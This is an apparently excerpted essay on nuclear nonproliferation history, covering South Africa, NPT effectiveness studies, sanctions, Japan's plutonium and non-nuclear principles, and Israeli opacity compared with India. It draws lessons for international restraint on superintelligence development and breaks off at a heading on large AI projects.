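Outside pressure delayed South Africa's nuclear programme but did not end it. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for an underground test in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from several governments, but it went on to build the weapons. Miller lists the American sanctions against South Africa from 1975 to 1982 as a failure.

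F. W. de Klerk ordered an end to South Africa's nuclear weapons programme after he became president in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and his government wanted to end the country's isolation. Technicians had taken the weapons apart by the time South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the weapons until March 1993. The IAEA then checked the records and the material. Some historians suspect that white leaders also wanted to avoid leaving a nuclear arsenal to a government led by the African National Congress.

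The norm had not stopped South Africa from building nuclear weapons, but it affected what the country could gain by giving them up. Joining the treaty was a recognised way for an outcast government to show that it meant to behave differently. This was useful only to leaders who wanted to be accepted, and earlier leaders had put their own security first.

### Security, politics or norms

The political scientist Scott Sagan set out three explanations in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996). In the security model, states build the bomb when they face a serious threat they cannot meet another way. In the domestic politics model, they build it when it serves particular scientists, officers or politicians, who may exaggerate the threat to get their way. In the norms model, the decision depends on whether the bomb symbolises what a modern and important state should have or what a respectable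 state should not have. Sagan mainly argued that different cases need different models, and he used South Africa's disarmament to show that security and domestic accounts can both fit the same events. His models therefore help organise evidence, but they do not measure how much each cause contributed.

Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) develops the domestic explanation by comparing nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East. It finds that leaders whose political survival depends on trade and foreign investment tend to renounce the bomb, because pursuing it would put both at risk. Leaders who rely on a closed economy have less to lose. South Korea and Taiwan seem to fit this theory poorly at first, since both were building export economies when they started their weapons programmes, but they fit it better later, when they gave those programmes up. However, trading states in East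 Asia also depended on the United States for their defence, so it is hard to tell whether their leaders feared the reaction of investors or of Washington.

In *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), Maria Rost Rublee uses ideas from social psychology to argue that norms help explain why states forgo nuclear weapons. She distinguishes leaders who are persuaded that the weapons are wrong from leaders who conform because other states reward restraint and punish its absence. She traces both processes in Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany. Her method shows how officials talked and when their arguments changed, but it cannot fully establish why they acted, because a government that gives up a bomb because of cost or fear has good reason to say it acted on principle.

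### Does joining the treaty make a difference?

Statistical studies can cover many more countries, but self-selection makes their results hard to interpret. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and all built weapons, while most countries that did join never tried to. The treaty may have restrained its members, or it may simply have attracted countries that had no interest in the bomb.

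CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three kinds of NPT members. Some never wanted a bomb and lost nothing by joining. Some wanted one but joined under pressure, or for the sake of nuclear technology, and then found inspections and the threat of punishment too great an obstacle. Others joined under one government and regretted it under the next. Outsiders cannot tell them apart, because a state that wants a bomb will pretend it doesn't. Of thirteen earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

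In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for self-selection. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, given its circumstances, and then matched members with very similar non-members, treating each country in each year as a separate case. In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for a non-member and 1.14 per cent for a member.

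Matching can only correct for what researchers can observe. A country secretly uninterested in the bomb would be more likely to join the treaty and less likely to start a weapons programme, and researchers would mistake the effect of that lack of interest for an effect of the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS calls their analysis the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can settle the question, since nobody can assign treaty membership at random.

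If the treaty changed what all states thought acceptable, it restrained some non-members too. Comparing members with non-members would then understate the norm's effect, even if it measured the effect of membership perfectly.

### The threat of sanctions

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that countries that depended heavily on the United States for trade or defence were less likely to start a weapons programme after the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that committed the United States to punish countries seeking the bomb. These laws made the threat of punishment believable. He used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

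This would explain why sanctions look so ineffective. In his later book, he finds that sanctions stopped a programme already under way in only three of 22 cases. Countries that expected sanctions and could not withstand them never started, so the United States mostly punished those that had decided to accept the consequences. In Saunders and colleagues, Fuhrmann compares this to judging a speed limit by the number of tickets, which leaves out the drivers who slowed down. South Korea and Taiwan gave in because they had started before the laws existed and had misjudged the risk. In his dissertation, Miller (2014) also concludes that sanctions can stop a running programme when a dependent state has underestimated how likely they are.

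A country that considers building a bomb and decides against it seldom leaves a record, so Miller has to infer deterrence from patterns. His measure of dependence includes American troops and military aid. Countries that had these had more to lose from sanctions, but they also had less need for their own bomb. The timing supports Miller, because the pattern appears only after the United States made its threats credible. But in the same decade, the NPT came into force in 1970, and supplier countries began to coordinate their controls on nuclear exports from 1974. Miller finds much the same pattern after allowing for which countries had joined the NPT. As Fuhrmann objects, that adjustment does not capture how the treaty's existence affected all countries.

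Outside pressure may also work through civil nuclear power. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a power programme gives a state the skills to make a bomb but makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more expensive for the state. Taiwan's power stations, which ran on American fuel, had this effect. Using a statistical model that follows states into and out of weapons programmes, Jones finds that latency makes states more likely to pursue and acquire the bomb. It also makes them more likely to stop, since they know they could easily restart.

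### Did power do the work?

Sceptics can point out that a norm is hardly needed to explain three of the four cases. The United States forced Taiwan and South Korea to stop, and South Africa disarmed when its security improved. According to a memorandum published by the Stanton Foundation, most scholarly accounts attribute restraint to alliances, pressure from great powers, technology and domestic economics, and treat the NPT as marginal or irrelevant. Robichaud describes the alliance bargain as a transaction in which the United States protected allies that went without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact.

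The two superpowers also shared an interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. Andrew Coe, one of the reviewers in Saunders and colleagues, summarises an argument he made with Jane Vaynman that if the United States had let its friends acquire the bomb, the Soviet Union would have let its own friends do the same. Neither side would have gained much, and both would have lost influence over newly armed allies, so they colluded to stop everyone else. On this view, the NPT records a deal that the two governments would have enforced even without a treaty.

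That account leaves out the political difficulty of enforcement. A great power that singles out one country looks like a bully, and other governments may refuse to help. When nearly every state has promised not to build the bomb, the same demand amounts to asking a government to keep its word. Fuhrmann suggests that the treaty makes sanctions easier to justify and broad international sanctions more likely, because it makes clear what states should not do. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds the argument, made by the treaty's defenders, that inspections reduce each state's uncertainty about what its neighbours are doing and so make cheating riskier. Amadae, Miller and colleagues review a book by the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons that combines both explanations. She credits the regime more than any other factor for keeping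 the number of nuclear-armed states in single digits, but says that it worked because the United States led it and backed it with force. She warns that the regime could collapse if American dominance declines.

The norm also lasted longer than American officials had reason to expect. In 1965 President Johnson's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation reported that other countries were unlikely to abstain indefinitely if the two superpowers kept up their arms race. The race continued for another two decades, and most countries abstained anyway. American pressure explains part of this, but it can hardly explain why many states never started a weapons programme.

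Power seems to best explain why some states gave up programmes they had started, while the norm seems to best explain why so many others never started one. But the two are hard to separate even in these cases. Miller himself says that states that depend on the United States are probably also more receptive to norms it sponsors. The United States also did not always enforce the norm. It went easier on Pakistan's programme after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 because it needed Pakistan's help.

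### Who could put pressure on the leading AI developers?

The United States could stop Taiwan and South Korea from building the bomb because it protected them and could threaten to leave. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which have no such protector. Their governments can withhold licences, contracts and chips from the companies, but a government that wants its companies to win will not use that power to stop them.

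Robichaud expects computing power to be the choke point for AI, and its suppliers have some leverage. A few firms outside the United States and China make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Several are in Taiwan and South Korea, which gave up nuclear weapons under American pressure and now make things that American AI companies can't easily replace. But both countries still rely on the United States for defence, so they are very unlikely to cut it off, though they might join it in cutting off China.

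The Cold War precedent is more encouraging for countries other than the United States and China. If those two agreed that nobody should attempt superintelligence, they could enforce the rule on third countries much as Washington and Moscow did with the bomb. The Quincy Institute argues that nonproliferation works better when the great powers act as partners. But the Cold War superpowers were far worse at restraining themselves, and Robichaud notes that they still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. A norm against superintelligence would have to bind the United States and China first, and no other country is strong enough to hold either of them to it.

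## Japan: a capability that is tolerated

Japan was on McNamara's list in 1963. Like Sweden and Taiwan, it never built a nuclear weapon, but unlike them it kept and expanded the means of making one. It has a uranium enrichment plant, rockets that can put satellites into orbit, and more separated plutonium than any other country without nuclear weapons. The United States has accepted all of this, though it made Taiwan dismantle a small laboratory and made South Korea drop a purchase from France.

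### Plutonium, plants and rockets

Reactors produce plutonium in their fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the used fuel. Japan, which imports most of its energy, wants the plutonium for new reactor fuel. It owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). About 9.9 tonnes were in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France, where Japanese power companies had sent used fuel for reprocessing. The stock in Japan grew by 1.3 tonnes during the year because a shipment of finished fuel arrived from France. Japan separated no plutonium in 2025 and used none in its reactors. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, the other non-nuclear-weapon states that publish figures under the same guidelines, have almost none.

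The IAEA defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kilograms. By that measure, the stock in Japan equals about 1,240 significant quantities (9,900 kg ÷ 8 kg), and the whole stock equals about 5,550. Headlines such as TASS's *Japan possesses enough plutonium to make thousands of nuclear warheads* rest on calculations like this.

Japan is much less ready to build a bomb than its plutonium stockpile suggests. More than three quarters of the plutonium is in two other countries, whose governments would have to release it. Nearly all the rest is in powder or reactor fuel, mostly mixed with uranium, and technicians would have to extract it again while inspectors watched. Japan would still have to design and build a warhead and fit it to a missile. In 2006 the newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported on an internal government study which estimated that a prototype warhead would take three to five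 years. Outside analysts have often guessed a year or less, usually without saying whether they mean one crude device or a usable arsenal.

Japan plans to separate more plutonium at Rokkasho, in the northern prefecture of Aomori. Japan Nuclear Fuel began building the plant in 1993 and meant to finish it in 1997. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) counts 27 postponements since then. Trouble with a furnace that turns waste into glass stopped test operations for about three and a half years, and the regulator imposed much stricter standards after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Suzuki (2023), in *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga*, called a 2024 target wishful, and the company abandoned it the following August. The deadline is now the end of March 2027. The governor of Aomori says the plant "will definitely be delayed" again, but the national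 government insists the date stands.

*New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) summarises the company's latest plan. The plant would extract its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in late fiscal year 2027 and 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal year 2030. A neighbouring plant would turn 2 tonnes into fuel that year. At those rates Japan would separate plutonium faster than it turned it into fuel, although its Atomic Energy Commission adopted a policy in 2018 of reducing the stock.

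Japan Nuclear Fuel also enriches uranium at Rokkasho for power reactors, under IAEA safeguards. Japan's space agency has launched satellites on large solid-fuel rockets, which share much of their technology with long-range missiles, and has brought capsules back through the atmosphere from asteroids. But a missile force requires much more than a satellite launcher, and the engine of the agency's newest solid-fuel rocket exploded in ground tests in 2023 and 2024.

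### How other governments came to accept it

Japan's leaders considered nuclear weapons before they renounced them. In December 1964, two months after China's first nuclear test, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told the American ambassador that if other countries had nuclear weapons, it was only common sense for Japan to have them too. President Johnson responded in January 1965 by assuring Sato that Japan could count on the American nuclear deterrent.

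Between 1967 and 1970, a group of academics secretly studied for the cabinet's research office whether Japan could and should build nuclear weapons. Yuri Kase describes their report in *The Costs and Benefits of Japan's Nuclearization* (2001). They concluded that Japan could make a small number of plutonium weapons. But they thought an arsenal would be expensive, alarm the neighbours and isolate Japan, and would still not protect a population crowded into a few large cities. They advised relying on the United States. In a 1969 policy paper, Foreign Ministry officials wrote that Japan should do without nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make them. The Japanese press revealed both documents in 1994.

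Sato took a firmer line in public, telling parliament in December 1967 that Japan would not possess or produce nuclear weapons, or permit their introduction into the country. Parliament endorsed these three non-nuclear principles in resolutions of 1971 and 1976, as LB.ua's *Японія може дозволити американським кораблям з ядерною зброєю заходити до портів* (2026) notes, but it never made them law. The first two principles largely match Article II of the NPT. The third goes further, because Article II does not mention weapons that stay under an ally's control.

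Japanese governments did not fully keep the third principle. They tacitly let American ships carrying nuclear weapons call at Japanese ports. In 1969 Sato secretly agreed with President Nixon that the United States could bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa in an emergency. A Foreign Ministry inquiry made much of this public in 2010.

Japan signed the NPT in February 1970 but ratified it only in June 1976. Some conservatives in the ruling party wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. The nuclear industry wanted inspections no more intrusive than those in Western Europe, and the government negotiated those terms before ratifying.

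Within a year, Japan and the United States were in a dispute over plutonium. After India's 1974 nuclear explosion, President Carter wanted to discourage reprocessing everywhere, and he tried to stop Japan from starting up its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai. The United States had a say because it had supplied the fuel. Japan replied that it had joined the treaty and had few energy sources of its own, and Carter let the plant operate within limits. For the next decade, Japan had to keep asking the United States for permission to reprocess. In 1988 the two governments replaced this arrangement with an agreement that gave American consent in advance for thirty years. The agreement has continued since 2018, and either side can end it with six months' notice.

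Japan brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force in 1999. In 2004 the agency first reached its "broader conclusion" about Japan, meaning that it found no sign of diversion or of undeclared nuclear activity and judged that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. In June 2026 it reached the same conclusion for 2025.

### Inspection, alliance, reputation or public opinion

Japanese officials most often cite openness as the reason Japan's capability is tolerated. The Cabinet Office accounts for the country's plutonium to the kilogram every year and says it publishes more than the international guidelines require. In *Reference Material*, an article for a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, Matsukubo objects that the figures have become less informative since the end-of-2022 release. The authorities now combine two operators' holdings and no longer give details for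 each facility and process.

Even complete accounts could not prove that no plutonium had been diverted. In 2025 Japan's reprocessing facilities recorded 3.2 kilograms of plutonium as unaccounted for, which may reflect only measurement errors or powder stuck to equipment. That is less than half a significant quantity, but the plants separated no plutonium that year. For a working reprocessing plant, the IAEA assumes a measurement uncertainty of about one per cent. At Rokkasho's planned output of 3.2 tonnes a year, this would be 32 kilograms, or four significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and samples, but other governments still have to decide how much to trust Japan.

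The alliance with the United States gives other governments one reason to tolerate Japan's capability. An American promise to defend Japan removes much of the motive for a Japanese bomb. The alliance also gives the United States leverage, because it could demand back the material and equipment it has supplied if Japan exploded a nuclear device or broke its safeguards agreement. But South Korea is also an American ally, belongs to the NPT and accepts inspections, and it still lacks Japan's freedom to reprocess. South Korea had a secret weapons project in the 1970s, whereas Japan is known only to have studied the idea. Japan had also finished a reprocessing plant by the time Carter objected, so he was asking it to give up something it already had.

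These other causes partly explain Japan's good reputation, which comes from decades of clean inspections and from never having had a known weapons project. The reputation matters to Japan's power companies because they import their uranium and could lose their suppliers if Japan broke its commitments.

Japan's strong public opposition to nuclear weapons grew out of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and since 1955 Japanese law has limited nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. Jacques Hymans, in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011), puts more weight on institutions. He argues that so many bodies can block a change in Japanese nuclear policy that a government would find it very hard to turn the civil programme towards weapons. The history of the Rokkasho plant supports his argument, since successive cabinets have wanted the plant for more than thirty years and have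 not managed to open it.

Other countries probably would not have tolerated Japan's capability without inspections, because they could not have verified where its plutonium was. But the inspection results seem to have led to trust largely because of Japan's alliance with the United States. The academics of 1967–1970 rejected the bomb largely for strategic reasons, and the American guarantee was central to their advice. American consent also allowed Japan to reprocess spent fuel on a large scale. China and North Korea have access to the same IAEA conclusions as the United States, but both still accuse Japan of wanting a bomb.

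### Is Japan hedging?

Political scientists say a state is hedging when it keeps the option of building a bomb without deciding to build one. Vipin Narang distinguishes three forms in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022). A technical hedger accumulates relevant technology with no clear plan to use it for weapons. An insurance hedger prepares for the possibility that its protector will abandon it. A hard hedger goes further towards a weapon but stops short because its leaders cannot agree to complete it. Narang classes Japan as an insurance hedger, and both Sato's conversation with the ambassador and the Foreign Ministry paper of 1969 fit this description. If Narang is right, the main sign to watch is Japan's confidence in the United States, since more plutonium would not by itself bring a bomb closer.

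The size of the plutonium stock fits the insurance explanation less well. A state that wanted only insurance would hardly need 44 tonnes, most of it in Europe. From the 1950s on, Japanese planners expected reactors running on plutonium to free the country from imported fuel. Their prototype, Monju, leaked coolant in 1995 and barely ran again before the government decided in 2016 to scrap it. After Fukushima, few ordinary reactors were available to burn plutonium. Much of the stock is therefore left over from a failed energy policy. Officials who also wanted a nuclear option did not need a separate programme for it, so both explanations can be true.

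Latency can be useful to a state that never builds a bomb. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe studies how Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran used the possibility of a bomb to win concessions from a superpower. Such a state has to convince the superpower both that it might build the bomb if refused and that it will not if it gets what it wants. A state with too little technology cannot make the threat credible, but too much makes its promise of restraint hard to believe. Volpe finds that latency is most useful around the point where a state becomes able to produce fissile material. Sato's Japan was close to that point when it obtained Johnson's assurance. By the same reasoning, Japan's much larger capability today should be worth less in bargaining, because any hint of using it would cast doubt on Japan's promises.

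Matthew Fuhrmann's *Influence without Arms* (2024) describes three ways in which latency could also deter attack. A latent state can threaten to build a bomb if someone attacks it, threaten to retaliate later with a weapon it does not yet have, or leave a rival unsure whether it already has one. Fuhrmann's statistical and case evidence suggests that latency can strengthen deterrence and bring diplomatic influence, but can also set off arms races and preventive strikes. Latency works best for states that do not appear to be seeking weapons, because a latent state that shows signs of a weapons programme gives its enemies a reason to attack before it finishes a bomb.

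*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), an earlier study by Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, points the same way. It examines when governments attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000. They were more likely to do so under any of three political conditions: if the two countries had recently fought, if their foreign policies diverged widely, or if the target was highly autocratic. The study covers few attacks, and latent states differ from others in wealth and alliances as well as technology, so its findings are stronger evidence of a correlation than of a cause. Even so, the findings help to explain why Japan's tonnes of plutonium have caused less alarm than much smaller quantities elsewhere.

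### The argument over the third principle

Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025, a year after publishing a book questioning one of the three principles. According to Okaz's *بعد 81 عاماً على كارثة هيروشيما وناجازاكي.. اليابان أمام معضلة نووية جديدة*, she wanted to keep the bans on possessing and producing nuclear weapons. But she thought a strict ban on introducing them was unrealistic for a country that relies on extended deterrence, the American promise to use nuclear weapons in its defence if necessary. She has since avoided committing herself, saying that her government still upholds the principles "as a policy" while it revises Japan's three main security documents. It plans to finish the revisions by the end of 2026.

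Others in the governing camp have been more direct. Blueconomy's *Giappone, il governo accelera sulla revisione dei principi non nucleari* reports that her coalition partner, Nippon Ishin, has asked for a "realistic consideration" of the third principle and has mentioned possible visits by American submarines with nuclear cruise missiles. In July 2026 Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi called for discussion of nuclear matters "without any taboos" (Herald Business, *North Korea slams Japan's 'neo-militarist forces' over nuclear ambitions*). He pointed to France, which is enlarging its arsenal, and Finland, whose parliament had lifted a ban on bringing in nuclear weapons the month before (Haqqin.az, *Япония держит равнение на Францию и Финляндию*). Nobukatsu Kanehara, a former senior official, gave the strategic argument in The Japan Times' *Japan port call by a nuclear-armed ship would help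 deter China* (2026).

By mid-November the government was leaning towards a compromise but had not announced a final text. Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026), which relays the Japanese agency Kyodo, describes the leading option as keeping the three principles unchanged while allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies. An American ship carrying them could then visit temporarily during a grave crisis. Fakti.bg's *Pyongyang* traces the idea to 2010, when Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada said that if Japan's security could be guaranteed in no other way, the government would have to decide and explain itself to the public. Later governments kept to his answer, but writing it into the national strategy would turn a reply in parliament into declared policy.

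The proposal has met resistance at home. Survivors of the atomic bombings joined a protest outside parliament in November 2025, and 22 civic groups in Nagasaki have since issued a joint statement against revision, according to Global Times' *Takaichi’s claim on nuclear policy wording*. The government is also considering deleting a reference to the principles from its arms export rules, and a former minister from Takaichi's own party warned that the reaction at home and abroad could outweigh any benefit (UA.News' *Japan considers removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms transfer rules*).

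China has treated the discussion as a threat to the nonproliferation norm. *Çin, Japonya'nın nükleer silah karşıtı üç ilkesini revize etmesi olasılığına tepki gösterdi* reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called a possible revision a "serious provocation" and said that Japan's duties under the NPT were not negotiable. The treaty is a weak argument against port calls by nuclear-armed American ships, because Japan would gain no control over the weapons. But Lin also demanded that Japan end its cooperation with the United States on extended deterrence, which suggests that Beijing objects to the alliance at least as much as to the revision. North Korea's state news agency claimed that Japan is trying to become a nuclear-armed state. Takaichi had told the UN General Assembly in September that Japan would keep strengthening the nonproliferation regime.

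South Korea's position is different because it depends on the same American guarantee as Japan. In September it joined Japan and the United States in an exercise to test their readiness for North Korean missile and nuclear threats, LB.ua notes. Even so, *Japan nuclear policy* (2026), from The Korea Daily, a Korean newspaper in Los Angeles, presented the plan as breaking a 59-year taboo. A looser Japanese policy could also help South Koreans who want their own country to have more freedom to reprocess fuel or to build a bomb.

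An American port call would not bring Japan closer to having its own bomb, and the IAEA would have no reason to change its conclusion. But China and North Korea treat the proposal as evidence of Japan's intentions. Under the nonproliferation norm, governments tolerate another country's capability when they believe its stated intentions, and that belief depends on politics as well as inspection. An AI developer close to being able to build superintelligence would likewise need to give outsiders something they could check, and governments would need a reason to trust the findings. The United States could trust Japan partly because it protected Japan and supplied its fuel. It has no such relationship with China, so an AI agreement between the United States and China would have to rely much more on inspection.

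## Israel: an arsenal that is not declared

Israel assembled its first nuclear devices in 1967. Under a policy known as opacity, it has never officially confirmed or denied having the arsenal that others believe exists. Japan's capability is tolerated partly because Japan opens its plants to inspectors, while Israel won tolerance for actual weapons with nearly the opposite policy. Although Israel never joined the NPT, American officials wanted to hold it to the nonproliferation norm and spent much of the 1960s trying to prevent an Israeli bomb, until President Nixon decided that the United States could accept one if nobody publicly acknowledged it.

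### Dimona and its visitors

Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion began the project in the second half of the 1950s, when only three countries had nuclear weapons. In 1957 France agreed to help Israel build a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and a secret plant for extracting plutonium from the used fuel. According to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*, Israeli leaders had the Holocaust in mind and saw the bomb as a guarantee of the country's survival.

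Much of what historians know about the American response comes from Avner Cohen, who has written two books on Israel's bomb, and William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that gets official documents declassified. Cohen and Burr (2015) found that US diplomats first heard of Dimona in the summer of 1960, from an American businessman in Tel Aviv. That December an intelligence committee reported, correctly, that the site was for weapons and would include a plutonium plant. In *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, Burr and Cohen (2024) write that they know of no other American intelligence report from those years that was so definite. Later analysts treated the plutonium plant as an open question until the late 1960s.

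President Kennedy wanted American scientists to inspect Dimona. Israel gave them stage-managed tours in 1961 and 1962, which raised more suspicion. In the spring of 1963 Kennedy demanded two visits a year. Ben-Gurion answered with letters about the Arab threat and the danger of another Holocaust, and he resigned on the day the American ambassador was due to deliver a near-ultimatum. Kennedy sent almost the same letter to the next prime minister, Levi Eshkol, warning that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. After more than six weeks Eshkol agreed in principle to regular visits, though not to two a year. The National Security Archive (2019), which published the letters, counts six annual inspections between 1964 and 1969 and concludes that they did little to prevent or deter Israel from building the bomb.

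Before the visits began, an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission pointed out that visitors who could not examine the plant's internal records could not account for its nuclear material, and so could not rule out military use. The visitors found no evidence of weapons work in 1964 or 1965. In February 1967 Israeli sources told the US embassy that the plutonium plant was finished or nearly so and that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The State Department's intelligence office could neither prove nor disprove this and asked the next team to look into it. Israel assembled its first devices on the eve of the war that June. In July 1969 members of the last team complained that their own government would not back a real inspection in which they could ask directly relevant questions.

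### The understanding of 1969

Since 1965 Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, was negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets to Israel, and he asked Ambassador Yitzhak Rabin what the word meant. Rabin personally thought a country introduced nuclear weapons by testing one or officially acknowledging it. Warnke thought that having all the physical components was enough. The two governments completed the sale, and each kept its own interpretation. As with "manufacture" in the NPT, leaving the word undefined made agreement possible, but here it also meant that Israel could have an arsenal without breaking its promise as Rabin understood it.

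Nixon's senior officials at the Pentagon and the State Department agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and stop its weapons programme. They disagreed mainly about how hard to push, and whether to threaten to withhold Phantom jets. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote in July 1969 that failing to pressure Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" that left American security in Israeli hands. Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage, which Burr and Cohen (2014) think left the United States with none.

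Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, set out the reasoning in a memorandum of 19 July. He would have preferred Israel not to have the bomb, but he doubted that Washington could control the programme and thought Israel might already have weapons. He believed the only achievable aim was to persuade Israel to keep them secret. In *Israeli Nuclear Program*, Kissinger (1969) argued that the international consequences would begin only when the public knew about the weapons. According to extracts in Ynetnews, he feared that the Soviet Union would then give the Arab states a nuclear guarantee.

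He also listed two objections to supplying the jets on the condition that Israel kept quiet. The deal would make the United States an accomplice, and a government that claimed to oppose proliferation would find it hard to defend. Israel could also let the world know what it had, "indirectly but unmistakably", without breaking its promise.

Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir met alone on 26 September 1969. Historians have found no record of the conversation in either country's archives, so they infer what the two agreed from what officials later wrote and did. The documents suggest that Meir promised that Israel would not test, declare or otherwise reveal nuclear weapons, and that Nixon stopped pressing her in return. In October Rabin formally told Washington that Israel would not become a nuclear power. In February 1970 he told Kissinger that, in light of the September meeting, Israel did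 not intend to sign the NPT. The White House ended the visits to Dimona without telling lower-level officials, who were still trying to schedule one that June. When a congressman asked the State Department in 1975 what it knew, the department refused to tell Congress it was certain that Israel had nuclear weapons, although the CIA was willing to say that Israel had produced them (National Security Archive, 2006).

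### What silence gave each side, and what it cost

Israel got a deterrent without the penalties and open rivalry that a declared arsenal might have brought. Arab governments could suspect that Israel had the bomb without having to explain to their own people why they had none. The United States did not have to choose between punishing a friend and openly making an exception for it. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) notes that in 1969 it was still uncertain whether governments would ratify the NPT. A public exception for Israel at that point might have discouraged countries such as Japan and West Germany from giving up the option of building nuclear weapons.

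Israel's policy of opacity survived a detailed public disclosure. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs and an account of the plant to the London *Sunday Times*, which published them in October 1986. Experts who examined his evidence for the paper estimated that Israel had made enough plutonium for 100 to 200 weapons. By the time the story ran, Israeli agents had lured him from London to Rome and taken him to Israel by force. An Israeli court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he served 18 years in prison, more than half of them in solitary confinement. The government still neither confirmed nor denied what he had said, and the United States did not change its policy. Opacity evidently never depended on the world's ignorance, because foreign governments could tolerate an arsenal they believed existed as long as no official statement forced them to respond.

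Because Israel releases so little official information, outsiders can only estimate what it has. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, estimates that Israel had about 90 warheads in January 2026, fewer than Vanunu's evidence had suggested forty years earlier. It finds no conclusive public evidence that Israel has tested a nuclear weapon, although many analysts suspect that Israel was responsible for a double flash that an American satellite recorded over the South Atlantic in 1979.

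The silence also disadvantaged other members of the NPT, because the treaty required Arab states to accept inspections and forgo the bomb while their neighbour did neither. At the 1995 conference on extending the treaty, Egypt and other Arab governments demanded something in return. The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, which helped secure the treaty's indefinite extension without a vote. Little progress followed. In 2010 the parties agreed to hold a conference on such a zone in 2012, but the organisers postponed it and it never took place. At the 2015 review conference, a draft final document would have had the UN Secretary-General convene one by March 2016, whether or not every state in the region had agreed on the terms. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected that provision,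 and the review conference ended without an agreed document.

The damage was limited, since the NPT stayed in force and no Arab state left it. But each dispute over the zone gave governments that dislike the treaty a valid example of a rule that American allies need not follow.

### India's louder route

India offers the best test of whether other countries tolerated Israel's arsenal because Israel kept silent about it. India also stayed outside the NPT and built an arsenal, but it exploded its devices openly. In May 1974 it set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries began the meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear exports. India had shown that it could build a bomb, but for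 the next 24 years it maintained that it had not decided to.

India gave up that ambiguity in May 1998, when it tested five devices in three days and declared itself a nuclear-armed state. Pakistan followed with its own tests within the month. The Security Council condemned both countries and told them to stop their weapons programmes. American law required sanctions on any country that tested a bomb, other than the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, so President Clinton cut off most aid, credit and arms sales. Japan, until then India's largest donor, suspended new loans.

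The United States began easing its sanctions on India within months and lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when it needed help in Afghanistan. In 2005 President George W. Bush offered India civil nuclear cooperation, largely because he wanted it as a partner against a rising China. India agreed to separate its civil plants from its military ones, put the civil plants under IAEA safeguards and continue its voluntary halt to testing. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against selling to countries that do not accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India kept its weapons, and SIPRI estimates that it now has about 190 warheads.

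So a country can announce its bomb and still be forgiven. India even received an exemption that Israel has never been given. South Africa, like Israel, kept its weapons secret, but the secrecy did nothing to end its isolation, which was mainly a response to apartheid. Lasting tolerance of India and Israel seems to have depended on how useful each country was to the United States.

Silence did spare Israel the first round of punishment that India faced. Laws and resolutions need a triggering event, and Israel provided neither a proven test nor a statement. India waited 34 years after its first explosion for ordinary nuclear trade. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of silence, though, because the two countries differed in size, enemies and support in Washington, and Israel had its bomb before the NPT existed.

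### What a large AI project gives away

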